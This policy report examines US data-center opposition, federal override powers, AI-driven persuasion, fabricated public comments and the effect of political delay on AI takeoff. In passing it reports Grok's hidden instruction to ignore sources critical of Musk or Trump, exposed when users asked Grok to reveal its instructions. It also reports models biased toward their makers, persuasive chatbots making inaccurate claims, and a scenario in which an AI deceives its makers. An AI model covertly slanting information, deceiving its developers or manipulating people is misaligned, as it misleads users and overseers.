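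Phillips-Robins and colleagues modeled a 100-megawatt data center in ten countries and found that a one-year delay would cost an American one $543 million, or about 5.5% of its lifetime value. The delay would also drop the United States from the top two in their ranking to fifth, behind the United Arab Emirates, Finland, Canada and India. But China is not one of the ten countries, so they show that delay makes other places more attractive to investors, not that China would gain. They also write that democracies need to stay ahead of their rivals, not to speed up the buildout overall.

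In the same model, a three-month delay would cost $178 million, so governments can ask for a lot in return for speed. Phillips-Robins and colleagues suggest that governments offer faster reviews to projects that use clean energy, invest in the grid or make tax commitments.

### Chip sales to China

The administration weakened its argument in December 2025 by agreeing to let Nvidia sell H200s, the kind of AI chip China lacks, to approved Chinese customers. By May 11, 2026, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to Lau and colleagues. If each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its server and cooling, they could fill twelve 100-megawatt data centers. Residents who are told to accept a data center for the sake of the race could reasonably object that their government has approved chip sales to data centers in China.

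None of those chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments to China. Supporters of such sales argue that Chinese companies with access to American chips have less reason to develop their own. But if compute decides the race, withholding chips protects the American lead without putting a data center next to anyone's home. In November, House leaders of both parties supported adding chip restrictions to the annual defense bill.

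### What federal powers can override

No federal agency has general authority over where a private company may build a data center. The administration has narrower powers, and most of them cannot displace a local or state refusal:

| Federal power | Displaces a zoning board? | Displaces a state permit? |
|---|---|---|
| Faster federal permitting | No | No |
| Federal land and Energy Department sites | Probably, on that land | Mostly not |
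| Rules for connecting large users to the grid | No | No, but could take over some connection decisions |
| Emergency electricity orders | No | Some environmental limits on power plants, temporarily |
| Defense Production Act | Doubtful | Doubtful |

Trump's July 2025 order tells agencies to speed up federal permit reviews for qualifying data centers. This helps a developer who wants to fill wetlands, for example, but many projects on private land need few federal permits. *NTIA Adviser Floats Data Center Guidance for States* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department has also explored guidance that states could adopt or ignore. Federal policy can still weaken local opponents indirectly. Morgan Butler, an environmental lawyer quoted in Context's *As Trump promotes data centres, communities push back*, said the administration's strategy would deprive local governments of information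 they need for zoning decisions.

Building on federal land is the best way around a zoning board. In July 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its own sites, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina, for private data centers. The Interior Department has looked for public land too. But some state law still applies on federal land. In *California Coastal Commission v. Granite Rock* (1987), the Supreme Court let California require an environmental permit from a company mining in a national forest, while assuming that the state could not control how the land was used. A data center on federal land might escape zoning but still need a state air permit for its generators.

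The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power markets. In October 2025 the energy secretary asked it to take charge of connecting users of more than 20 megawatts to high-voltage lines, which states and utilities had mostly handled. That December the commission ordered PJM to write rules for data centers beside power plants. Such rules can determine who gets a connection and who pays for it, but not whether a data center may be built on a particular site. They would also do little to end a freeze in Texas, because ERCOT's grid is mostly outside the commission's jurisdiction.

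The administration has used emergency electricity orders more aggressively. In May 2025, days before a Michigan coal plant was due to close, the Energy Department ordered it to keep running, then renewed the order repeatedly. A power plant that obeys such an order is excused for up to 90 days at a time from state environmental rules that conflict with it. But the orders cover only the supply of electricity, not the buildings that use it.

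The Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, lets the president put defense orders ahead of other customers' and finance production. It could get a data center its transformers sooner, but its original power to condemn land lapsed in 1953. Trump invoked the act in April 2020 to keep meatpacking plants open during the COVID-19 pandemic. Officials suggested that this could override local closures, but they persuaded plants to open rather than ordering particular ones to do so.

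Washington can also penalize refusal financially. Trump's December 2025 order on state AI laws threatens some states' federal funding. According to The Regulatory Review, the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, pointed out that this part of the order has no exemption for data center laws.

Congress could go much further, since most of these limits come from statutes. Since 1947, gas pipeline companies with a federal certificate have been able to condemn land along their routes. Saxena reports that an AT&T executive has called for federal permitting rules that override conflicting state ones. But the permitting bill that cleared a procedural vote in the Senate on November 9 is better known for making data centers pay for the transmission upgrades they need.

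State governments can override towns far more easily, as West Virginia did. Utah's Military Installation Development Authority, a state body, can overrule county zoning. It approved early plans for Stratos, an AI campus of up to 9 gigawatts in Box Elder County. The county's commissioners voted unanimously for the project, citing national security as well as economic benefits, so the authority did not need to overrule them.

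Stuart Adams, who chaired the authority and was president of the state senate, lost his Republican primary in June 2026 by 43% to 34%, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Midterm Voters Sent Data Centers a Message* (2026). Two of the county commissioners who had supported Stratos also lost. Residents feared that the project would use scarce water and strain the grid, and the appeal to national security evidently did not outweigh those fears.

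### Whether the argument persuades

Gold reports in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* that 80% of American adults in a 2025 Gallup poll wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. This shows that speed alone has little appeal. But the poll had people choose between safety and speed, and some might answer differently if the alternative were losing to China. A person can also want both strict rules for AI models and plenty of data centers to run them.

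In a poll from the summer of 2026, about six in ten Americans supported limiting the number of new data centers, including most Democrats and most Republicans, according to WFTV. Politicians had been making the race argument for well over a year by then, and opposition had grown anyway. Opposition might have grown more without the argument, so the trend does not prove that the argument has no effect.

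Researchers could measure that effect by reading the argument about China to a randomly chosen half of respondents. They would then ask everyone whether they would accept a data center nearby and whether the state should be able to overrule a town that refuses one. The second question matters because a person might accept the national argument and still want the data center somewhere else.

Republican campaign officials did not expect the president's enthusiasm to protect their candidates. In August their Senate campaign committee warned AI companies operating in Ohio that the backlash could hurt Senator Jon Husted, who lost in November by about five points. Pew found that 58% of adults disliked politicians who supported building data centers near their homes, according to FOX 2 Detroit.

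### What the administration said about local refusals

Trump made his best-known remark in the same August 31 post that mentioned China. He wrote that the only reason a community would not want data centers was that it wanted to end up "backwards and poor". Most of the post was about jobs and lower taxes, which suggests that he did not expect the race with China to persuade people by itself.

His position was less consistent than that post implied. Earlier in August he had called Texas's freeze a mistake, but he also said that he was "not taking positions" and that other communities wanted the data centers. He added that a Republican who opposed them was "OK with me", according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump says it’s ‘OK with me’ if Republicans disagree with him* (2026).

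On November 6, three days after the midterms, Hassett told CNBC that data centers had plenty of room to grow and that the administration thought local communities should decide whether to host them. Reuters' *Kevin Hassett, de la Maison Blanche, estime que la croissance des centres* confirms the substance, but his exact words are less certain because Freedom Bunker, which printed a version of them, could not find a transcript or video.

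Hassett's concession was limited. He expected near-term projects to stay on schedule despite local votes, and later construction to favor states with more receptive governors, according to EconoTimes' *Hassett Says Trump Respects Communities Opposing Data Center Projects* (2026). He also thought residents might change their minds after weighing the benefits. In a post after the election, Trump promised to work with states that wanted to get rich from AI and said only foolish leaders would turn the money down, according to Lidovky.cz's *Budu spolupracovat se státy, které chtějí zbohatnout díky AI, napsal Trump*.

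By November 20 Trump was again warning that the backlash could make the country lose its lead over China. He threatened a "tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centers abroad, although he had not yet told his staff about the idea. He advised communities to bargain: "Make the deal. They have plenty of money. Take it." The administration's tone changed more than its policy, since before the election it had criticized local refusals without trying to override them.

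### What would make the argument stronger

A visible Chinese lead in AI would most help the argument for overriding local refusals, because opponents could no longer reply that the United States is already ahead. Administration officials keep saying that it is. Hassett said the country had "a big lead" in the same November interview in which he warned about vulnerable systems.

A military crisis over Taiwan would make the threat from China much more vivid, but it could also cut off access to the island that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and new data centers would be of little use without those chips.

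During the Second World War, the government overrode local people quickly. In early 1943 it took more than 600 square miles around Hanford, Washington, to make plutonium for the atomic bomb. It ordered about 1,500 residents to leave, some within 30 days, and would not tell them why. Landowners could go to court over the price but could not keep their land. But the country was already at war, and the government owned the plant. A company that wants to build a private data center in peacetime has neither advantage.

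The MX missile is a closer precedent because the threat was serious but there was no war. In 1979 President Jimmy Carter approved a plan to move 200 of the nuclear missiles among 4,600 shelters in Nevada and Utah, so that the Soviet Union would not know which to attack. Most of the land was federal, and no zoning board could have stopped the project. But ranchers and environmental groups fought it, Republican senators from both states turned against it, and leaders of the Mormon church condemned it in May 1981.

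President Ronald Reagan dropped the plan that October, even though he was rapidly expanding the military. Local opposition wasn't the only reason, since critics in Washington had doubted that the shelters would protect the missiles. The Air Force later put 50 MX missiles into existing silos in Wyoming, where people already lived among nuclear weapons. Hassett similarly expects developers to favor states that still welcome data centers.

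## Whether AI persuasion could manufacture consent

Speeches about China have won little consent for data centers. AI might win more by changing people's minds in conversation. Companies could also use it to fake public support or to control what people read about the buildout. Success at one of these is weak evidence of success at the others. A chatbot that persuades people in an experiment may never reach a county's residents, and enough fake letters can sway a regulator without changing the public's mind.

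### Experiments on changing minds

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments so far. The researchers had 76,977 British adults chat with one of 19 language models, which argued for a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared the final ratings with those of people who had not had a persuasive conversation. On average the models moved opinion by 9.4 points. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would have moved it by an estimated 15.9.

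The most persuasive technique was to supply a lot of facts. Models told to do this moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point. Extra training could matter more than size. Adding a second model to pick the most persuasive of at least a dozen possible replies raised a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, which matched a much larger commercial one. A developer or a citizens' group could therefore build a persuasive chatbot without a leading AI company's help.

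The models were less accurate when they were more persuasive. Overall, 81% of their claims were rated accurate, but for one version of GPT-4o the share fell from 78% to 62% when its instructions emphasized facts. In the most persuasive combinations, about 30% of claims were inaccurate. The false claims probably weren't what persuaded people, because telling a model to invent information made it no more persuasive. The models may have erred because they made so many claims.

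*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) covers elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, as well as a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelics. Its experiment on the 2024 presidential race included more than 2,000 Americans. Likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points toward Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale after talking for about six minutes with a chatbot that favored her, according to Bailey and Torres (2025) in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*. That is a larger shift than video advertisements usually achieve, though it does not mean that 3.9% of these voters changed their vote. The chatbots' factual claims were again unreliable, especially when they argued for right-wing positions, as Vargiu and Nai (2025) point out in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*.

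Researchers disagree about whether conversation itself adds much to AI's persuasiveness. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that interactive and tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. In the larger British experiments, however, conversations were 41–52% more persuasive than a 200-word message.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four later experiments in which AI competed against people with a talent for persuasion. The analysis covered 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people, who were not told whether they were writing to a person or a machine. The human debaters chose the issues, were paid for their preparation time, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

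| Persuader | Average shift on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 12.9 |

The AI's main advantage was speed. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers slowed the AI down and shortened its messages to match, it did no better than the coached debaters. Whether participants thought their partner had made things up was also almost unrelated to the share of false claims in the conversation.

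AI was also better at persuading people to donate small sums. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking with the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for talking with canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years.

Most of these effects fade. About a third of the shift in Lin and colleagues' experiments remained after a month, as did 36–42% of the shift in the 2025 British study. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed their participants again, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect or any effect on donations.

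### Who would have the conversation

The researchers paid participants about £12 an hour, and the political conversations in the 2026 study typically lasted 14 minutes. Someone who is angry about a data center has little reason to give its developer's chatbot that much time. If 2% of a town's adults did, and each moved by 12.9 points, the town's average would move by about 0.26 points (0.02 × 12.9). Even if every adult had one conversation, the average would be only about 1.9 points higher several months later, when the rezoning might still be undecided.

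A temporary effect could be valuable to a developer facing a close referendum, who would care about opinion on election day rather than ten months later. Among participants who had initially opposed a position, 48% supported it immediately after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a person. But the developer would still have to get voters to talk to the AI, and those most willing to do so may not be the ones it needs to persuade.

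The experiments also tested general policy questions, in which most participants had little personal stake. A homeowner may be harder to persuade about a building across the road. The AI's advantage over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among people who already knew more about an issue, and opponents who have spent months reading permit applications know a lot about the project. Opponents can use AI too, and an inexpensive chatbot could help a small group that can't afford canvassers.

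Nature Asia (2025) adds that participants in Lin and colleagues' experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them, so a real campaign could have a different effect. The effect could be larger if people didn't realize a company was trying to influence them, or smaller if they distrusted the company from the start.

### The emails to Southern California's air regulator

Officials often judge public opinion by the messages they receive, which are easier to fake than opinion itself. In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people, considered two rules meant to move homes away from gas heating. The rules would have set sales targets for electric models and charged manufacturers, distributors and installers fees starting at $100 for a gas furnace and $50 for a gas water heater.

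More than 20,000 comments opposed the rules, according to GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of a Los Angeles Times investigation. An agenda item usually drew no more than a handful. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, organized the campaign through CiviClick, a company that advertises AI tools for writing customized letters to officials. He did not say who paid for the campaign.

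The district's staff contacted a small sample of the supposed senders. Of the five who replied, two confirmed their messages and three said they knew nothing about them. Some of the messages were therefore probably unauthorized, but even if those five were a random sample, the share could plausibly be anywhere between 15% and 95%. CiviClick's chief executive said the company had contacted more than half a million people, so thousands of the messages could have been genuine.

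It is also unclear how the campaign used AI, so the evidence doesn't show that the comments were "AI-generated." Still, a fake campaign would be harder to spot if a language model made each letter different, because officials can recognize and discount 20,000 copies of the same letter.

The board rejected the rules by 7 votes to 5. Agency insiders said the emails had almost certainly influenced the decision, but they may not have determined it. Two members would have had to switch sides for the rules to pass. Nearly 40 local governments also opposed the rules, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to sue. Environmental groups have since called for an investigation, according to Canary Media's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules*.

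### Fake support and opposition in data center disputes

A similar dispute involves Project Jupiter, a data center campus in southern New Mexico for Oracle and OpenAI. Its developer needs a state air permit for gas-powered fuel cells. Bowling (2026) reported in *New Mexico residents say their names used without permission to support Project Jupiter data center* that residents of three cities said canvassers in Project Jupiter T-shirts had asked for their opinions and email addresses. They had all expressed doubts or opposition, but identical letters of support soon appeared under their names on the state's website.

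The state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, then examined all 17,419 comments on the permit. About 60% used the same letter in favor of the project, and most of those listed out-of-state phone numbers. Bowling (2026) reports in *New Mexico AG finds ‘substantial share’ of Project Jupiter public comments raise concerns* that another 22 comments, in the names of officials, governments and organizations, came from one computer. Several of the officials said they had not written or authorized the comments.

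The other side's comments were suspicious too. About 4,700, mostly opposed to the permit, came from 17 internet addresses. An environmental group forwarding its members' letters through its website could produce that pattern, but so could someone inventing names. Torrez said he had not established who sent any particular comment or what they intended. He asked the environment department to set the questionable ones aside until someone had verified them.

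The false letters do not seem to have helped the project. Bowling (2026), in *New Mexico Environment Department to hold hearing for Project Jupiter data center air quality permit*, reports that complaints about them contributed to the state's decision to hold a public hearing. The permit was still under review in November.

The vice mayor of Coweta, Oklahoma, received a message supporting a data center called Project Atlas and contacted the resident whose name was on it, who had not written it and opposed the project. Public records contained nearly 300 almost identical messages, and a council member reportedly received one in the name of a relative who had died two years earlier. Nobody has publicly established who sent the messages. The developer abandoned the project at the end of March 2026 after strong local opposition. This account comes from The Blaze's *Nothing says fake grassroots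 like an email from a corpse* (2026), an opinion column that relies heavily on an opponent of the project.

Fake support is probably more useful against a large regulator than a small town. Coweta's vice mayor could ask a letter's supposed sender whether it was real, but an agency responsible for 17 million people can verify only a tiny sample. Developers who generate their own power often need permits from state agencies, so those agencies are more likely targets than zoning boards. Fake letters would do little in a referendum, where officials count only ballots. Neither data center case is good evidence of what AI can do, because the letters were nearly identical and a language model could easily have varied them.

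The same methods can manufacture opposition. Dozens of comments against a $98 million solar farm in Ohio appear to be fabricated, according to SEJ's *Are Faked Public Comments About To Tank An Ohio Solar Farm?*. In June 2026 OpenAI said that suspected China-linked accounts had tried to influence the American debate over data centers (Collins 2026, *OpenAI says suspected fake China-linked accounts tried to sway the debate*). OpenAI has an interest in that claim, and a few fake accounts could not explain opposition in so many towns.

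Supporters of data centers have used the possibility of foreign influence to dismiss real opponents. Kevin O'Leary, the lead investor in Utah's Stratos project, claimed to have "irrefutable" evidence that protest organizers were working for the Chinese government. He later said he had no evidence and now faces a defamation suit, according to *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims* (Richards, 2026). As fake letters become more common, officials will find it easier to ignore genuine ones. This could hurt residents more than companies, which can also hire lobbyists.

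### Who owns the assistants and platforms

Several companies that need data centers also run the services where people learn about the buildout. Google runs its search engine, YouTube and the Gemini assistant. Meta owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and Microsoft owns Bing and Copilot. OpenAI runs ChatGPT, and Elon Musk controls the social network X and its assistant, Grok. Any of them could make criticism of the buildout slightly harder to find. Hackenburg and colleagues note that AI suppliers could also decide which positions their models can be used to argue for, which would give these companies influence even if every campaign had access to the same technology.

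Grok has already shown how easily this can happen. In February 2025, users found that it had hidden instructions to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI executive blamed an employee, and the company removed the instruction. Users caught it because Grok would reveal its instructions when asked. A small change in how a social network ranks posts would be much harder to notice.

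*DarkBench* (Kran et al., 2025) tested models from five companies for bias toward their makers and found that some promoted their own developers' products. It did not measure bias on AI policy, which is different from favoring one's own chatbot. Researchers could test for policy bias by asking assistants from several companies to assess the same data center proposal, changing only the name of the company behind it. A model that consistently rated its own maker's project more favorably would be biased, whatever the proposal's merits.

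A biased answer could have a large effect on someone who knows little about a subject. In one experiment in *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* (2022), 1,138 American voters asked a simulated voice assistant about two Australian politicians. A single biased answer shifted voting preferences by more than 40%, by the researchers' measure. Few of these voters would already have had an opinion about the politicians, so the result applies better to a resident who has just heard of a proposed data center than to one who has opposed it for a year.

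Companies can also use the services people depend on as leverage. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) reports that in November 2026, House Democrats accused Google of planning to cut off its search engine for schools that disable AI for students. If the accusation is accurate, Google could increase AI use in schools without persuading anyone that it is a good idea.

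Older methods of controlling information, such as legal threats, still work, at least for a while. In September 2026, an environmental law group took down a critical report on Project Jupiter less than a day after releasing it, because the developers' lawyer had sent a letter alleging inaccuracies. The group checked the report and had put it back online by mid-November, according to KRWG's *Report critical of Project Jupiter back online after attorney’s legal threats* (2026). The lawyer still says the report contains errors.

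### Meta's small-town advertisements

Most of the industry's known attempts at persuasion have been conventional. Meta spent $6.4 million on television ads in November and December 2025, in markets that included eight state capitals, according to Magzter's *Meta Ad Campaign Aims to Sway Public Opinion of Data Centres*. One ad showed a diner, a farm and a high school football field in Altoona, Iowa, while a narrator credited Meta's data center with bringing jobs. California legislator Diane Papan told the New York Times she worried that towns would commit to the industry and regret it ten years later (*Meta Campaigns to Change Opinions on Data Centers*, 2026).

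Developers have also advertised locally. In Delaware, Starwood Digital Ventures used Facebook to promise jobs and low property taxes, according to Grist's *Data centers are facing an image problem*. Build American AI, a group tied to the super PAC Leading the Future, recruited social media influencers, who emphasized the race with China. *Big Tech's PR Playbook for Overcoming Data Center Opponents* (Jackson and Totoni, 2026) reports that journalists have also accused the group of running fake accounts on X.

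Opinion moved sharply against data centers during these campaigns. By December 2025, towns or counties in at least 14 states had adopted moratoria (Ruddock 2025, *The Real Race for an AI Moratorium*). By August 2026, three-quarters of Heatmap's respondents opposed a data center near their homes. The advertising did not reverse the trend, but opinion might have moved further without it. Meta's two months of advertising also cost only about 0.001% of the $600 billion it said it was investing in the United States. Meta concentrated the ads on state capitals, so it may have been trying to reach legislators more than the neighbors of its sites.

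This failure is weak evidence about what AI could do, because a television advertisement cannot answer a viewer's objections. The persuasion experiments are a better guide, but they used models that were no longer the best available by late 2026. More capable models may not be much more persuasive, though. In the 2025 British study, a tenfold increase in the computing used to train a model added only about 1.6 points to its persuasive effect.

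Greater reach could matter more. If people regularly ask an assistant to explain their electricity bill or summarize a rezoning notice, the company that owns it won't have to recruit them for a conversation about data centers. The company could influence them slightly many times a year, and repetition might keep the effect from fading, a possibility that Hackenburg and colleagues leave to future research. This persuasion would still have to compete with people's continuing experience of their bills and of noise from nearby data centers.

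## How much a political delay slows takeoff

Whether or not companies persuade the public, resistance affects takeoff only by delaying compute. If some data centers open a year late, the industry's total compute falls less than a year behind schedule, because the others still open on time.

### Politics in models of takeoff

Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) presents the best-known quantitative model. In it, AI's abilities depend on effective compute, the amount of compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software using it. As AI improves, companies invest more in it, and it takes over more of the research that produces better chips and software. Davidson measured takeoff as the time between AI that could do 20% of cognitive work and AI that could do all of it, and his median estimate was about three years. The model has no variable for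 politics, so job losses in it can't cause a moratorium, though a user could simulate one by making spending on hardware grow more slowly.

GATE, an economic model published in 2025 by the research institute Epoch AI, leaves even less room for political resistance. In the model, compute automates tasks, which raises output, and a single planner decides how much of that output to reinvest, so nobody can block a project by refusing a permit. In an essay on lead times that appears to date from late 2025, Epoch AI concedes that GATE does not very explicitly model steps that must happen one after another, such as building a chip factory before filling a data center. Epoch AI also doubts GATE's result that the best policy would be to invest $25 trillion in AI immediately.

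In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu ask whether AI could make the world economy grow about ten times as fast as it does now. They examine nine objections, including regulation. They think most are unlikely to be decisive, but they list how intense the regulatory response would be among the main open questions. They do not estimate how long regulation might delay growth.

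*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which Davidson wrote with Rose Hadshar for the research group Forethought, describes how AI could speed up physical production. AI would first direct human workers, then run robot factories that build more robots, and perhaps eventually use nanotechnology. The essay's growth rates are estimates of what labor, machines and materials would allow, so they don't account for political delays, such as a county refusing to host a factory.

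In *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, AI development continues despite public hostility. Ten thousand people protest in Washington in late 2026, and most Americans come to disapprove of the leading AI company. In one of the two endings, a committee of officials and executives does slow the project, but mainly because of evidence that the AI has been deceiving its makers. Later, governments set up special zones where robot factories can expand without the usual bureaucratic delays.

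Only *AI 2027* and Erdil and Besiroglu's review give political resistance a real role, and neither work turns it into a number of months.

### From delayed projects to delayed compute

A short calculation gives a rough number. Suppose companies plan additions of compute that double every *T* months, and a share *s* of those additions arrives *d* months late. The late projects opening today are the ones planned for *d* months ago, when planned additions were smaller by a factor of 2^(−d/T). Total additions therefore fall to a fraction *r* of the plan:

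r = (1 − s) + s × 2^(−d/T)

The industry is then adding compute at a rate it had planned to reach some months earlier. The lag, in months, is:

lag = −T × log₂(r)

Goldman Sachs attributes 45% of planned American capacity to states likely to restrict data centers further, as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Democrats Spent Year Demanding Data Center Moratoriums* (2026), so the example sets the share *s* to 0.45. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, so the example sets the doubling time *T* to 10 months. With a 12-month delay, *r* is about 0.75 and the lag is 4.2 months.

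If companies never build the 45%, *r* is 0.55 and the lag is 8.6 months, the longest that any delay to this share could cause at this rate of growth. If half of the affected projects move to other states without losing time, *s* falls to 0.225 and a 12-month delay causes a lag of about 2 months.

Total compute falls behind more slowly than additions do, because existing data centers keep running. With steady growth, total compute reaches the same lag after *d* months. The formula also assumes that every later project in the affected states opens *d* months behind schedule. If a state instead lifts a one-year freeze and builders catch up, the lag shrinks.

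Goldman's figure is one of several. Cleanview's *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America’s Planned Data Centers*, using the firm's own project tracker, counts 158.6 gigawatts of planned data centers in nine states whose governor or governor-elect has promised or imposed a pause. The National's *Democrats’ midterm gains put US data centre boom under pressure* (2026) uses Cleanview's data to reach 37%, but counts only the five states where Democrats took the governorship from Republicans. *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (Nishant and Valetkevitch, 2026) reports an estimate by analysts at the bank UBS that pauses could put around 30% of the capacity expected in 2028 at risk. The consultancy Rystad Energy calculated that only 16% of the planned capacity it expects companies to complete still needs approval.

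With a ten-month doubling time, these estimates produce quite different lags:

| Share affected | Basis | Lag if 12 months late | Lag if never built |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | Goldman's states likely to restrict further | 4.2 months | 8.6 months |
| 41% | States with a governor who backs a pause | 3.8 months | 7.6 months |
| 30% | UBS estimate for 2028 | 2.7 months | 5.1 months |
| 16% | Expected capacity still awaiting approval | 1.4 months | 2.5 months |

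These are shares of American capacity, but AI companies can also use compute abroad. If the United States builds three-quarters of the world's new AI capacity, roughly its share of advanced clusters in 2025, Goldman's 45% becomes about 34% of the world total. A 12-month delay would then set takeoff back by about 3 months.

### How much planned capacity is real

The highest percentages in the table probably overstate the effect, because developers announce far more than they build. In *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America’s Data Center Pipeline* (2026), Rystad Energy expects companies to complete 121 of the 300 gigawatts they have announced for 2027 to 2030. It expects them to complete only 49 of the 191 gigawatts announced for 2029 and 2030.

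Some of the rest are duplicate applications. Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026) notes that developers often apply in several regions at once and go ahead only at the best site. If a moratorium blocks one of three applications for the same data center, the developer may lose its preferred site without losing any compute.

The new moratoria would also mostly spare projects already under way. Cleanview counts 56.7 gigawatts under construction nationwide. *The election's data center glitch*, by Dabbs, cites a count of 86 gigawatts from the data firm Aterio and quotes a portfolio manager who thinks this is enough to keep builders busy through 2028. Cleanview and Aterio evidently count construction differently.

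If Hinojosa imposes a new pause in Texas in January 2027 and it lasts until new rules take effect that September, Rystad estimates that about 3 gigawatts will open at least three months late. Without a new Texas pause, about 1 gigawatt would be late nationwide. The 3-gigawatt estimate assumes that agencies take two months to issue permits after the pause. If they took six to eight months, about 7 gigawatts would be late.

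In a harsher case, the pauses last another year and delay more than 10 gigawatts. The country would then have about 170 gigawatts at the end of 2029 instead of 177. Rystad expects companies to add about 49 gigawatts over 2029 and 2030, so building the missing 7 would take about three and a half months at that pace. Most of the delayed capacity would still open by the end of 2030.

Gordon Johnson, who runs the investment adviser GLJ Research, said Hinojosa's victory could stall 13 gigawatts in Texas, according to CBS News' *Midterm elections could zap the data center buildout, experts say*. That is more than four times Rystad's main estimate, but "could stall" is a looser standard than Rystad's, which gives speculative projects little or no weight.

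Before the election, Goldman expected opposition to data centers to have little effect in the near term. In October it raised its forecast of American data center capacity at the end of 2026 by 5 gigawatts, to 64, and cut its forecast for the end of 2027 by 5, to 90, according to CNA's *Goldman sees US data center growth intact despite opposition*. Refusals to approve data centers in 2026 would mostly affect capacity from 2028 anyway.

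### Delays that overlap, and delays that spread

The *d* in the formula should be the extra time that politics adds, which may be less than the length of a moratorium. If a developer has to wait 18 months for transformers and can order them before it has a permit, a 12-month wait for the permit may add nothing to the schedule. In May 2026, Goldman still ranked shortages of supplies and labor as the most common causes of delay. Rystad found that slow construction alone pushes nearly a third of the capacity it expects for 2027 and 2028 past its planned year, far more than the pauses do.

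Epoch AI's essay on lead times estimates how long a company must wait for compute at different levels of investment:

| What the company must do | Investment | Typical wait |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About half a year |
| Build a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
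| Substantially upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build an advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

A zoning fight affects only companies that need more chips than they can rent in existing buildings, which now include the leading AI laboratories. But at the largest scale, a new chip factory might take so long to build that a year-long dispute over the data center would make little difference.

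Determined builders have beaten these typical times. xAI's first Colossus data center took 122 days to build. In more recent tracking, Epoch AI found that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years.

Political resistance can also slow projects in states without restrictions if it makes it harder for neoclouds such as CoreWeave to borrow the money they need to build. The cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default rose to a record after the midterms, according to Nishant and Valetkevitch, though higher interest rates may also have contributed. Officials can also impose costs that last longer than any pause. Virginia will require large users that sign contracts from January 2027 to commit for 14 years and post collateral of up to $1.5 million per megawatt, or up to $1.5 billion for a 1,000-megawatt data center. Rystad expects rules like this to have a more lasting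 influence than moratoria, mostly by discouraging speculative projects.

National averages also hide large differences between companies. Cleanview found that OpenAI's entire planned pipeline is in states whose new governor had backed a pause. For a company in that position, *s* is close to 1 for projects it has not yet started, and the lag equals the full delay. OpenAI could rent compute elsewhere, but it would have to compete with other companies for it. Hindustan Times' *The Election Day Revolt That Threatens America’s AI Boom* reports that OpenAI's senior leaders were discussing whether to lower expectations for their 2027 capacity the day after the election. If one lab is well ahead of the others, a delay to it could matter more for takeoff than the national lag does.

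### How fast compute is growing

The ten-month doubling time is a questionable choice for *T* because it tracks the largest single site, while *T* should measure the growth of all additions. The record for the largest site also grows in jumps. In Epoch AI's series for computing power, it stayed at about 100,000 H100 equivalents (a unit based on one of Nvidia's AI chips) from September 2024 until February 2025, when an expansion of Colossus doubled it. The trend in that series is a doubling every seven months, faster than for electrical power because newer chips do more computing per watt.

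Chip sales are a better measure of additions. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year, so it doubles every nine months. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives the same *T* for the performance of leading AI supercomputers. Total American data center capacity, for AI and other uses, is growing much more slowly. Goldman's October forecast implies that it doubles in about two years.

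The choice matters less than one might expect for a 12-month delay to 45% of additions, but it matters a great deal if companies never build them:

| Doubling time | What it measures | Lag if 12 months late | Lag if never built |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | Computing power of the largest site | 3.8 months | 6 months |
| 9 months | AI chips sold worldwide | 4.1 months | 8 months |
| 10 months | Electrical power of the largest site | 4.2 months | 9 months |
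| 24 months | All American data center capacity | 4.9 months | 21 months |

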